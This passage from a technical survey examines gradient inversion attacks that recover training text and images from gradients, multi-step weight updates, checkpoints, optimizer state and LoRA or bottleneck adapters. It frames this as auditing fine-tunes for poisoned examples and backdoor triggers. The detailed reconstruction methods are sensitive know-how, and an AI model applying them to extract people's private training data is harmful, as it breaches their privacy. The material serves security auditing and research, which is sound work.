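The attack SOMP takes a different approach to large batches. Instead of requiring every token to pass a strict test, Li and Li generate many candidate sentences and look for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. The attack has three stages:

1. Rank the vocabulary and keep the most plausible tokens, up to 3,200 of them for batches of 16 or more. The ranking uses the attention heads, which are separate slices of each attention layer. A token ranks higher if it fits the gradient well in several heads.
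2. Build sentences from these tokens from left to right. The search keeps a limited number of partial sentences at each position and scores them by their fit to the second layer's gradient and by how natural they sound to a language model.
3. Compute the gradient that each finished sentence would produce, and choose the combination of sentences that best explains the observed gradient.

For the third stage, Li and Li write the observed gradient as

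g ≈ α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_M g_M,

where gᵢ is the gradient of candidate i and almost all the weights αᵢ are zero. They find the non-zero ones by orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method in signal processing. It picks the candidate whose gradient points most nearly in the direction of the observed one, works out the best weights for all the candidates picked so far, and subtracts their contribution. It then repeats the procedure on the remainder until it has picked as many sentences as the batch contains or almost nothing is left.

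A small example shows why the subtraction is needed. Suppose two true texts have gradients (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 4), which average to (1, 1, 2), and a false candidate has gradient (2, 2, 0). Each candidate's score is the inner product of its gradient with the average, divided by the length of its gradient. The true texts score 1.00 and 2.24, and the false candidate scores 1.41, so the method picks the second true text first. Without the subtraction, it would pick the false candidate next. Subtracting half of (0, 2, 4) from the average leaves (1, 0, 0), on which the first true text scores 1.00 and the false candidate scores 0.71, so the method correctly picks the first true text. Subtracting half of that text's gradient then leaves zero.

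The last stage doesn't depend on the width as the span check does, because a full gradient has billions of entries and can distinguish many more texts. But it can only choose among sentences the first two stages have found. The second stage's preference for natural language could also make the search drop a nonsense trigger, as with LAMP.

Li and Li tested SOMP on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that they cut off at 512 tokens. These are their scores on GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, with ROUGE-1 first and ROUGE-2 second:

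| Dataset | Attack | Batch of 1 | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | DAGER | 99.2 / 94.3 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 69.3 / 39.2 |
| IMDB | SOMP | 99.5 / 96.5 | 98.3 / 93.6 | 94.4 / 89.3 | 88.4 / 73.5 |
| CoLA | DAGER | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 92.9 | 94.8 / 87.8 |
| CoLA | SOMP | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.3 | 98.7 / 94.5 |

Both attacks recovered single reviews almost perfectly, so length alone caused little trouble. Recovery was much harder when a batch mixed several long reviews, and SOMP's lead over DAGER grew with batch size. At a batch size of 16, SOMP scored 76.4 on IMDB and DAGER scored 31.6. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, although their ROUGE-L figures for smaller IMDB batches match their ROUGE-2 figures exactly. SOMP scored slightly higher at 16 than at 8, perhaps because Li and Li doubled the number of partial sentences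 the search keeps. They report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text at a batch size of 128, but show this only in a graph. Removing the matching pursuit stage hurt the results more than removing any other component.

SOMP looks promising for an auditor with a 4,800-token batch, but these results don't settle whether it can get past the token limit, because Li and Li do not report how many tokens their batches contained. Their DAGER scores are also hard to reconcile with those in *DAGER*. Four reviews of at most 512 tokens fill no more than half of GPT-J's width of 4,096, so DAGER should have recovered them almost perfectly, yet its ROUGE-2 was only 58.4. On GPT-2, eight reviews would fit only if they averaged fewer than 96 tokens, but DAGER still scored 68.2 on ROUGE-1. In the original tests on GPT-2, it never scored above 30.3 at a batch size of 128, where the texts clearly exceeded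 the limit. Li and Li reimplemented the attack, so different thresholds or numerical precision may explain part of the gap, and their reviews may have been shorter than the 512-token cut-off suggests.

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) deals with a different obstacle, dropout. Many developers train with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step and so disturbs the gradient. Earlier attacks assumed that it was turned off. The paper's attack, GRAB, alternates between guessing the text together with which units were off and searching for the best word order. On encoders such as BERT, it recovered up to 92.9% of the training text. With dropout on and the embeddings frozen, it beat LAMP by up to 48.5 percentage points. It did much worse in Li and Li's tests on GPT-J, a kind of model it was not designed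 for. There, its ROUGE-1 on IMDB fell from 46.1 to 19.7 as the batch grew from one review to eight.

### Images and tables

An image enters a fully connected layer as one long vector, and the attacker has to separate the vectors in the batch without a vocabulary to check candidates against. The attacks that separate them exactly rely, as SPEAR does, on the zeros that ReLU leaves in the error signal.

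*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces SPEAR's random sampling, which is too slow for large batches, with dictionary learning, a family of methods for explaining data as combinations of a few unknown ingredients. It starts from up to a million random directions and adjusts each one to make the sum of the absolute values in the resulting column as small as possible, which favours columns with many zeros. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it recovered this share of batches almost perfectly:

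| Neurons in the layer | Batch size and share of batches recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 | 20 images: 95%; 25 images: 77%; 30 images: 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 images: 100%; 100 images: 41%; 150 images: 0% |
| 4,000 | 100 images: 100%; 150 images: 100%; 210 images: 7% |

A different optimizer raised the last figure to 77%. Wider layers leak more images too, though the largest recoverable batch grows a little more slowly than the number of neurons. The limit is also much lower than for text, which is easier to recover because the attacker knows the vocabulary. An attacker could reliably recover 65 images from a layer of 1,000 neurons, but can recover several hundred tokens from GPT-2, which has a width of only 768.

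*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovers the images in a batch one after another, an idea borrowed from erasure codes, which reconstruct a message when parts of it are missing. If only one image in the batch activates a certain neuron, that neuron's weight gradient is the image multiplied by the neuron's bias gradient, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the image exactly. Suppose one neuron responds only to image A, a second to A and B, and a third to B and C. The attacker recovers A from the first neuron, subtracts A's contribution from the second neuron's gradients to obtain B, and then subtracts B's contribution from the third neuron's gradients to obtain C.

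A wrong subtraction would corrupt every later step, so the attack first checks each candidate. For every possible label, it computes the bias gradient the candidate would have produced and compares it with the observed gradient. A mixture of images matches under no label, but a real image matches under its true label, so the check also reveals the label.

The method used one gradient from a network with 1,000 neurons that nobody had tampered with. It recovered 99.7% of photographs from ImageNet at a batch size of 64 and 94.7% at 128, but only 17.5% at 256, because it soon ran out of neurons that responded to a single remaining image. It recovered 48.4% of handwritten digits from MNIST at a batch size of 64 and 1.7% at 128. For a table of smartphone motion measurements, it recovered 100% at 64 and 47.5% at 128. The method recovered unusual images first because they activated neurons that rarely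 responded to anything else. An attacker who can alter the network before training can recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many of the datasets, but an auditor cannot do this.

The abstract describes this network as "honestly trained", but its weights in the experiments were random. The network also had only two layers, and the method requires the first layer to be fully connected and use ReLU. A model like Llama passes its inputs through attention first and uses a smoother activation function that hardly ever outputs an exact zero. An auditor of a language model therefore can't apply either method directly.

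### Why other studies find inversion fragile

Two broad studies of image attacks report much more pessimistic results. Guo and colleagues analysed gradient matching, the approach that TAG and LAMP apply to text, and proved an upper bound on the reconstruction error. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values in an image, so quadrupling the batch doubles that term. The proof assumes that the mismatch between gradients is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is rarely true of a neural network. However, larger batches and higher resolutions also made recovery worse in their experiments.

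They also argue that recovery is harder when different examples have similar gradients. This happens when a batch contains many images with the same label, and more often in well-trained models than in untrained ones. Fine-tuning examples often resemble one another in format and subject, so the same problem could affect any attack on text that compares whole gradients, including SOMP's last stage. Repetition can help the span check, since identical tokens or openings take up less of the available width than distinct ones.

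In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues found that gradient matching mostly fails on modern image networks, even at a batch size of one. They gave the attacker the correct label, but of five architectures trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T yielded an image with recognisable structure. Small design choices could decide the outcome. In ResNet18, an older image network, reconstruction worked when normalisation came before each convolution but not when it came after.

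An attack may fail only because its search was poor. To test this, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and checked whether each step reduced the gradient mismatch more than any of ten random steps of the same length. For three object-detection networks in their normal training mode, at least one random step did better in 88 to 97% of cases, so the mismatch gave a search starting from noise no useful direction. Passing the test does not guarantee that an attack will succeed, since reconstruction still failed on two networks that passed.

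Most of the disagreement comes from differences in attack, network and data. Valadi and colleagues exclude attacks that compute the input directly from a layer's gradient, and they leave open whether their findings extend beyond images. Their findings therefore contradict neither *DAGER* nor the results of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, who also used ImageNet but attacked a small network that had random weights and a layer suited to their method.

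Valadi and colleagues suggest that the gradients themselves may contain too little information, though they say their experiments do not establish this. For text, failed gradient matching is poor evidence of missing information, because DAGER recovers whole GPT-2 batches exactly at sizes where LAMP, a gradient-matching attack, recovers almost nothing.

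## What survives when only the sum of many training steps is visible?

When a developer takes T plain gradient steps with a constant learning rate η, the finished weight update is

ΔW = −η Σₜ g(Bₜ; wₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T,

where g(Bₜ; wₜ₋₁) is the gradient of batch Bₜ at the weights just before step t. The auditor has only the first and last weights, w₀ and w_T. This creates a problem of drift: the weights move at every step, so the auditor no longer knows at which weights to compute the gradient of a guess. There is also a problem of mixing, because the sum runs together the gradients of every example in the dataset.

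A model with a single weight shows both drift and mixing. Suppose the weight w starts at 0, each training example is a number a, and the loss is ½(w − a)². The gradient is w − a, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards a. Training on 1 and then 3 moves the weight to 0.1 and then to 0.39. In the opposite order, it ends at 0.37. If both gradients were computed at the starting weight, it would end at 0.40, so these small differences come from drift, the change in the weight between steps. Mixing hides more from an auditor here. Training on 2 and then 2.1 also ends at 0.39, so an auditor who sees only the final weight cannot distinguish this dataset from 1 and then 3.

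Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, separate the same two effects for real networks. They write the average gradient over the T steps as the average gradient of the whole dataset along the hidden path, plus a remainder ξ̄ that comes from using batches. Suppose an attacker evaluates the whole dataset's gradient at one chosen set of weights, w̃. The error is then at most

L × (average distance from w̃ to the hidden weights) + ‖ξ̄‖,

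where L limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. The remainder is zero if every step uses all the data. It need not cancel out over a complete epoch, because each batch meets different weights.

### Recovering text from repeated sentences

The span check copes with a sum better than gradient matching does. In the formula for a linear layer's gradient, XᵀE, let X now hold the input vectors for every token in the whole dataset, and fill the error signal Eₜ with zeros for the tokens that are not in batch t. Then

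ΔW = −η Xᵀ(E₁ + E₂ + … + E_T).

*DAGER* points out that the columns of ΔW are still mixtures of the same input vectors. Further training steps change the proportions, but they add new input vectors only when they include new text.

This holds exactly in the first attention layer if the developer freezes the embeddings and the normalisation before that layer, as in the running example. It holds only roughly in the second layer, because the inputs there depend on first-layer weights that change during training. The attack computes those inputs using the starting weights, so it relies on the change being small. The summed error signal must also keep full rank, since a token whose error signals cancelled out over the steps would leave no trace in the sum.

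*DAGER* tested this on GPT-2 with a client that held 16 film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. By default, the client trained for 40 steps (10 epochs in batches of four) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Li and Li tested their attack, SOMP, with the same defaults. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, and each row changes at most one default setting.

| Setting | Steps for 16 sentences | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
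| 2 epochs | 8 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| 5 epochs | 20 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Default (10 epochs) | 40 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| 20 epochs | 80 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| Batches of 2 | 80 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Batches of 8 | 20 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Batches of 16 | 10 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 40 | 84.2 | not tested |

The learning rate mattered more than the number of epochs. Going from 10 epochs to 20 made no clear difference, perhaps because the model already fitted the sentences and its weights had almost stopped changing. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered DAGER's score by 11 points. SOMP, which was well ahead on large batches of long reviews, has no advantage here. Its scores also vary a little between runs. Li and Li list the default setting a second time with a score of 94.5.

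These experiments measure drift but barely test mixing. DAGER's client used all its data in the first four steps and repeated the same sentences in the other 36. The total number of tokens in those sentences was well below GPT-2's width of 768. Li and Li do not state how many sentences their client had, but it too trained for several epochs on a fixed set, so every epoch after the first repeated the same text.

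In the running example, each of the first 500 steps brings in 16 new texts. If the developer had trained the full matrices with plain gradient steps, a single batch would exceed the second-layer check's limit by 704 tokens. The first-layer check counts repeated tokens only once, but the 2.4 million tokens of ordinary text in those 500 steps would almost certainly include more than 4,096 different ones. Every token in the vocabulary would then pass the first-layer check, even with zero drift.

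Whether the span check works therefore depends on the number of different texts, not the number of steps. Under the same assumptions, an auditor could still read off the set of tokens from the first-layer update if a developer trained on 13 texts for all 1,500 steps, but not if the developer made a single pass over 8,000 texts.

### Approximating the hidden path

Researchers who work on images have concentrated on drift, the movement of the weights during training. One approach is to guess the data, replay the client's training on the guess, compare the resulting update with the real one, and adjust the guess. Each adjustment requires repeating all the training steps. An approach that needs less compute is to calculate the gradient on the guessed data at a few points that represent the weights' whole path.

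SME is an earlier attack that both of the following papers use as a baseline. It picks one point on the straight line between w₀ and w_T and adjusts the point's position along with the guessed images. Real training rarely follows a straight line, so NL-SME lets the point move off the line, with a penalty for moving far. It averages the gradients at two points on either side of that point, which captures some of the variation along the path.

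The PI-SME attack, introduced by Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, treats the update as an integral of the gradient along the path from w₀ to w_T. It represents the path as an adjustable curve and computes the gradient at seven points on it. It then takes a weighted average of these gradients using Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for approximating an integral from a few well-placed samples.

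Both papers measure success by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. A gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in the squared error of the pixels. These are the results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs:

| Attack | Where it computes the gradient | 100 steps | 250 steps | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' attack | At w₀ | 14.9 | 12.0 | Xia and colleagues |
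| SME | One point on the line | 21.5 | 18.2 | Xia and colleagues |
| NL-SME | Two points around an adjustable centre | 26.1 | 23.9 | Xia and colleagues |
| SME | One point on the line | 21.9 | 18.3 | Ghosh and Bhattacharya |
| NL-SME, earlier version | One point on a curve | 25.8 | 20.3 | Ghosh and Bhattacharya |
| PI-SME | Seven points on a curve | 26.5 | 23.2 | Ghosh and Bhattacharya |

Treating the update as one gradient at the starting weights works badly, but a good approximation of the training path restores most of the lost reconstruction quality. It is unclear which of the two newer attacks, NL-SME and PI-SME, is better. Ghosh and Bhattacharya compared PI-SME with an older version of NL-SME. The revised version scores slightly higher than PI-SME at 250 steps, but in a separate experiment. All the attacks get worse between 100 and 250 steps. A few steps may help, though, since NL-SME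 did best at 25 steps when Xia and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 250.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya also measured how much an attacker loses by using a single point. Using the true images and the full record of hidden weights, they looked for the point on the real path whose gradient best matched the direction of the update. The cosine distance at the best point was 0.024 after 100 steps and 0.045 after 250. Averaging over two points on their curve reduced it to 0.008 and 0.014. The comparison favours the curve, because they adjusted its shape to fit the update, while the single points had to lie on the real path. The best single point was 44% of the way along the path in the shorter run and 71% in the longer one, so no fixed position suits every run.

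More computation did not make up for a poor stand-in. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya ran the older NL-SME for 7,000 rounds instead of 1,000, the images it reconstructed were no better at 100 steps and slightly worse at 250, although its own measure of mismatch kept falling. A low mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction is accurate.

Like the text experiments, these tests repeat a small dataset. Xia and colleagues' client trained on 50 images, going through them 20 or 50 times in batches of ten. They also gave every attack the correct labels and used small networks with random starting weights. Reconstructions got worse when they increased the client's data from 10 images to 200, but the number of steps also rose, so the result doesn't separate the effect of mixing from that of drift. Ghosh and Bhattacharya found that PI-SME and its two closest rivals did worse when the images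 came from fewer classes, which is another bad sign for recovering fine-tuning datasets.

On the running example, the approach would also have more unknowns than numbers to match. A continuous guess at the whole dataset has 2.4 million token positions with 4,096 numbers each, or about 9.8 billion unknowns, while even a full update to the seven matrices in every layer supplies only 6.5 billion numbers. Many wrong guesses would therefore fit the update perfectly. Requiring the guesses to be real tokens would exclude most of them, but it would also bring back the enormous search that continuous guesses are meant to avoid.

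### An attack that can check its own results

*No More Guessing* (2026), by Diana, Xu and colleagues, describes an attack that can certify which of its reconstructions are correct. An auditor cannot use it because it requires a malicious server, but it shows how local training makes reconstruction harder even for an attacker who chooses the weights. The server sets up the first layer so that its neurons cut the space of possible records into thin slices. The difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients then depends only on the records in the slice between them. The server uses a span test across successive rounds to detect when it has isolated every record in a slice.

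When clients took one step on all their data in each round, the attack recovered all 2,048 records of a census dataset in 11 rounds, with no false records. When clients take several local steps, the boundaries between slices move during training. The next table gives the number of correct records out of 1,024 after 30 rounds, with the number of local steps per round in brackets.

| Local epochs | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
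|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 (8) | 803 (4) | 804 (2) |
| 2 | 419 (16) | 647 (8) | 863 (4) |
| 3 | 324 (24) | 521 (12) | 761 (6) |
| 5 | 259 (40) | 403 (20) | 547 (10) |

The number of steps explains most of the variation in how many records the attack recovered. It recovered 803 or 863 correct records after four steps, 560 or 647 after eight, and 259 after forty. The certificate also became less reliable. After five epochs with batches of 512, the attack produced 547 correct records and 138 false ones, so about one in five was wrong.

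### What the optimizer does to the span

The span check depends on ΔW being a weighted sum of gradients. Some common changes to plain gradient steps preserve this. For example, a learning-rate schedule gives each step its own η, which only changes how much each gradient contributes to the sum. Texts used while the rate was close to zero contribute less, and rounding may erase their contribution.

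Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum in which older gradients shrink by a constant factor at each step. With the usual factor of 0.9, an early gradient has almost ten times the weight of the last one in the total update. That update is still a weighted sum of the gradients, so it lies in the same span.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain gradient steps, it adds a multiple of the original matrix to the update:

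ΔW = −cW₀ − (weighted sum of gradients).

W₀ normally has full rank, so this extra term alone lets every token pass. But the auditor knows W₀ and could try different values of c until the rank of ΔW + cW₀ drops. This works only if the dataset is small enough for the weighted sum to have low rank.

Adam causes a more serious problem because it rescales every entry of the matrix separately. It divides a running average of each entry's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the first step, both averages come from the same gradient, so each entry changes by plus or minus the learning rate, apart from the tiny effect of a constant that prevents division by zero.

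The gradient of the toy text "salt water" had the columns (1, 2, 4), (−1, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 3), which all lie in the plane z = 2x + y, along with the embeddings of both words. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, which gives (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). These lie in the plane z = x, which contains the embedding of "stone", (1, 1, 1), but not those of "salt", (1, 0, 2), or "water", (0, 1, 1). After that step, the span check would reject both words in the text and accept "stone", which never occurred in it.

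Later steps use more history and keep more than the signs, but dividing each entry by its own divisor still moves the columns out of the original span. An auditor could undo this by multiplying each entry by its divisor, but only if the divisors were known and had barely changed during training.

The FedAvg experiments on text don't show how well inversion works under Adam. *DAGER*'s argument covers plain gradient steps at a fixed learning rate, and Li and Li do not name their optimizer. For images, Xia and colleagues explicitly leave out momentum and weight decay. The experiments are also far smaller than a real fine-tune. *DAGER*'s longest run has 80 steps on 16 sentences, compared with 1,500 steps on 8,000 texts in the running example.

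### What extra training records would add

In the one-weight example, a copy of the weight after the first step would show 0.1. The auditor could then work out that the first example was 1 and the second was 3. Saved checkpoints help in the same way, by splitting one long sum into shorter ones. For a full fine-tune with the running example's dataset, storing the modified matrices at four bytes per number would require the following:

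| Checkpoint saved | Number of saves | Texts in each interval | Tokens in each interval | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 | 8,000, three times each | 2.4 million, three times each | 26 GB |
| After each epoch | 3 | 8,000 | 2.4 million | 78 GB |
| Every 100 steps | 15 | 1,600 | 480,000 | 390 GB |
| Every 10 steps | 150 | 160 | 48,000 | 3.9 TB |
| Every step | 1,500 | 16 | 4,800 | 39 TB |

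Developers often save a checkpoint once per epoch, but this helps little with exact recovery because each interval still contains the whole dataset. Saving every 100 steps narrows down when the model learned something but leaves far too many tokens for the span check. Only a checkpoint at every step separates the batches. Even then, saving the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, can erase small updates. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00001 would usually be lost to rounding.

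Under Adam, even a checkpoint at every step doesn't reveal the gradients without the optimizer's state. That state includes the running average m of past gradients, which Adam updates by the rule

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ,

where β is usually 0.9. An auditor with two consecutive copies of m can therefore compute the gradient of the batch between them:

gₜ = (mₜ − β mₜ₋₁) / (1 − β).

The attacks on single gradients then apply, if the weights at that step are also available. A single copy of m is less useful, but it is still a weighted sum of gradients without Adam's entry-by-entry division. The last ten batches make up about 65% of its total weighting. In the running example, those batches contain 160 texts, again too many for exact recovery.

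Guo and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacker to know the training settings. They tried to reconstruct CIFAR-100 images by replaying the client's training on a guess of the images. After five epochs with batches of 16, they reached a PSNR of 14.9 with the correct settings, 12.2 with wrong ones, and 11.0 when they treated the update as a single gradient. With one image per batch, the correct settings gave 11.5, no better than the single-gradient method. Their best result with known settings was 15.2, still a poor image, so knowing the settings did not make up for the missing weights and gradients from intermediate steps.

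A record of the batch order contains no text, so its value depends on what else the auditor has. If the record also lists the source of each example, an auditor who distrusts the source of the 80 poisoned examples can search only the 74 or so batches per epoch that contain them, instead of all 500. Someone who has the training code and knows the number of examples can reconstruct the same order from the random seed. The seed also determines which units dropout switched off, which an auditor using an attack such as GRAB would otherwise have to guess.

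The seed is more useful for checking a dataset than for discovering one. If the developer provides 7,920 clean examples and claims that they produced the fine-tune, an auditor with the code, settings and seed can repeat the training and compare the weights. Rounding differs between machines, and small differences can grow over 1,500 steps, so the final weights might not match even if the claim is true. With a checkpoint and the optimizer state every 100 steps, the auditor can repeat each stretch separately, which gives these differences much less time to build up. A clear mismatch would then show which hundred steps are inconsistent with the developer's account, though it would not reveal the missing text.

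## How much does a low-rank adapter hide?

For a fully trained matrix, the span check recovers text as long as the batch contains fewer tokens than the model's width. A LoRA adapter of rank r lowers that limit to about r, because everything it learns about a token passes through r numbers. In the running example, the limit falls from 4,096 tokens (the width) to about 16 (the rank).

### The gradients of A and B

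An adapted layer takes an input vector x_t for each token t and computes

y_t = W₀x_t + sB(Ax_t).

A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x_t to r numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the output. Here the matrix multiplies its input from the left, so the input embeddings appear in the rows of a gradient matrix, not in its columns as they did in the earlier derivation. Let e_t be the error signal for token t.

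Raising the entry B_ij by a small amount raises entry i of y_t by s(Ax_t)_j times that amount. Adding up the effects over all tokens gives

∂L/∂B = s Σ_t e_t (Ax_t)ᵀ.

This gradient depends on the inputs only through Ax_t, which is r numbers per token. Two tokens with the same r numbers would be interchangeable in it, however different their embeddings.

Raising an entry in row j of A changes the output through column j of B, written c_j. Row j of A's gradient is therefore

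s [(c_j · e_1) x_1 + (c_j · e_2) x_2 + … + (c_j · e_b) x_b],

where b is the number of tokens in the batch. This is a mixture of complete input embeddings, just as in a fully trained matrix, but there are only r such mixtures instead of thousands.

B starts at zero, so every c_j and A's gradient are zero at the first step, and only B changes. An attacker who knows the starting A can still test tokens against B's gradient, because its rows are mixtures of the shortened inputs Ax_t. This test works only if there are fewer tokens than the rank r, and it separates right from wrong tokens less clearly because it compares vectors of only r numbers.

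### Why the span check needs no more tokens than the rank

In the toy example, "salt" has the embedding (1, 0, 2) and the error signal (1, −1, 2), and "water" has (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1). Suppose a rank-2 adapter with s = 1 has the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) in B. The rows of A's gradient are

- 3 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 1, 7)
- −1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 1, −1)

Both rows lie in the plane z = 2x + y, as before, and the check finds both words. A rank-1 adapter with only the first column would give the single row (3, 1, 7). Neither embedding is a multiple of that row, so the check would reject both words.

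In general, r mixtures can span all b embeddings only if b is at most r. If b is larger, the span is too small to contain the true embeddings, and almost nothing passes. In a fully trained matrix, by contrast, too many tokens fill the whole space, and every word in the vocabulary passes.

Some information survives above the limit. If a text had 300 perpendicular embeddings of equal length, the span of a rank-16 gradient would capture on average about 5% of the squared length of an embedding from the text, compared with 0.4% for a random vector. A method that ranks tokens by their distance from the span might use that difference, but real embeddings are far from perpendicular, which would make the difference harder to detect.

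An auditor can also pool the gradients of several adapters. The query, key and value matrices of an attention layer all receive the same inputs, so the rows of their three A gradients are mixtures of the same embeddings. With adapters on all three, the limit rises from r to 3r, or 48 tokens in the running example. Dropout inside the adapters would prevent this, because it changes each adapter's inputs separately.

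*DAGER* includes one test on LoRA, using Llama 3.1 8B, film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and a rank of 256. The model was first trained for three epochs so that B was no longer near zero. The attack then scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2. The batch size is unclear because the experiment's description gives 4 for the training, while the results table has a default of 16. A batch of 4 is more plausible because, at about 21 words per sentence, it contains about 84 words, well under the limit for a single matrix, while a batch of 16 contains about 336, which exceeds it.

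A rank of 256 is also unusually high. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives the typical range as 1 to 64 and calls the token condition unrealistic in practice for that reason. At rank 64, a single matrix has room for about three Rotten Tomatoes sentences, and at rank 16 it doesn't have room for one of average length.

### The random start of A

The DAGER test used a gradient together with the values of A and B at that step. A finished adapter is harder to work with, because its final A is the sum of a random starting matrix A₀ and everything that training added:

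A = A₀ + (mixtures of input embeddings).

This form holds for plain gradient steps in the first attention layer. An auditor who knows A₀ can subtract it and apply the span check to what remains. Without A₀, the random part hides the mixtures, because the rows of A do not lie in the span of the inputs. Adapter files usually contain only the final matrices. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) notes that many shared adapters come with incomplete metadata and few training details, so the random seed that would let an auditor regenerate A₀ is often missing too.

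Unlike A, B starts at zero, so its final value is exactly what training added. But its columns are mixtures of error signals, and an auditor has no list of possible error signals to test them against, whereas the vocabulary provides such a list for embeddings.

Multiplying the two matrices does not remove the random part either. After one plain gradient step from the standard start, the weight update is

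ΔW = sB₁A₀ = −ηs² G A₀ᵀA₀,

where G is the gradient that the full matrix would have had. Every row of this update is a mixture of the rows of A₀, which the computer drew at random before it read any text. The data affects only the proportions. Later steps bring real input embeddings into A, but the random directions stay in the sum unless weight decay shrinks them. A full fine-tune has no counterpart to this, since its update starts from a matrix the auditor can subtract.

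### Wider adapters leak more

LoRA is one of several ways to train a small add-on to a frozen model. An older design, the bottleneck adapter, is a small network placed between the model's layers. It projects each vector down to fewer dimensions, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and projects the result back up. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks this design with a method called UTR.

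UTR works in two stages. The first requires an adapter directly after the embedding layer. For each neuron in the adapter's down-projection, the attack divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, which gives a mixture of the embeddings that activated the neuron. It then keeps every token in the vocabulary whose embedding lies in the span of these mixtures. In the second stage, the attack assembles those tokens into sentences and tests each partial sentence against the gradient of the next adapter. To shorten the search, it discards candidates that contain the same word twice in a row, break grammar rules or are judged incoherent by a separate language model. An auditor would have to switch off those filters to find a trigger made of nonsense words.

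The attack's reported scores are above 99 on both ROUGE measures for batches of up to 128 texts on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Chen and colleagues also prove that the attack can recover at most as many different tokens as the bottleneck has dimensions. In the main experiments the bottleneck is half the model's width, so by the paper's figures it has 640 dimensions in GPT2-Large and 2,048 in Qwen. The table compares the average number of words in a batch with the ROUGE-1 score on GPT2-Large.

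| Dataset | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 123 words: 100 | 246 words: 100 | 493 words: 100 | 986 words: 100 |
| SST-2 | 306 words: 100 | 612 words: 100 | 1,225 words: 0 | 2,450 words: 0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 336 words: 100 | 672 words: 100 | 1,343 words: 0 | 2,687 words: 0 |

The bound explains the overall pattern. All four failures occur at about twice the bottleneck or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's left-to-right attention may be the cause, but the same model succeeded on 128 CoLA sentences, and Qwen2.5 also uses left-to-right attention.

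Some of the successes are harder to explain because the batches had more words than the adapter had dimensions. On GPT2-Large, the attack recovered CoLA batches of about 986 words through 640 dimensions, and on Qwen it recovered Rotten Tomatoes batches of about 2,687 words through 2,048. Repeated words explain part of this, because the bound counts only distinct tokens. Repetition helps less in GPT-2, where the same word has a different embedding at each position, and even less in the second stage, where each vector depends on the words before it. The attack accepts vectors within a set distance of the span, and Chen and colleagues found that a larger distance kept it working on larger batches. This tolerance and the language filters may together have let the attack exceed the strict limit.

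The margin over earlier attacks is also uncertain. For batches of up to eight, the comparison's LAMP scores on GPT-2 and BERT and its DAGER scores on BERT are identical to those that *DAGER* reports for full gradients, so they don't measure how the older attacks perform on adapters. Chen and colleagues also used only the first two layers of each model, partly to save memory.

The experiments on UTR and DAGER both show that recovery depends on how many independent mixtures pass through the narrowest part of the adapter. A bottleneck of 2,048 lets through 128 times as many as a rank-16 LoRA matrix. Chen and colleagues' attack recovered less when they narrowed the bottleneck, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how much an attacker could recover from a typical LoRA adapter. UTR also doesn't apply directly to LoRA, because LoRA has no bias or activation function between A and B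 and developers usually attach it to matrices inside the layers. Chen and colleagues exclude other kinds of add-on from the scope of their attack.

### Tampering with the base model

A malicious server can get around the token condition. In MineGrad, an attack by Sami and colleagues, the server alters the base model and the starting adapter matrices before sending them out. The altered position vectors and attention layers make each column of B's gradient consist almost entirely of the embedding at one chosen position. The server can still recover only r tokens from one layer, but it assigns different positions to different layers and so collects more than r tokens in total. An auditor cannot do this because the audit begins after training.

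### Image models with LoRA

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient inversion on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary that the attack could check, so it relies on gradient matching. It builds on GIAS, an older method that makes its guesses with an image generator trained on similar pictures.

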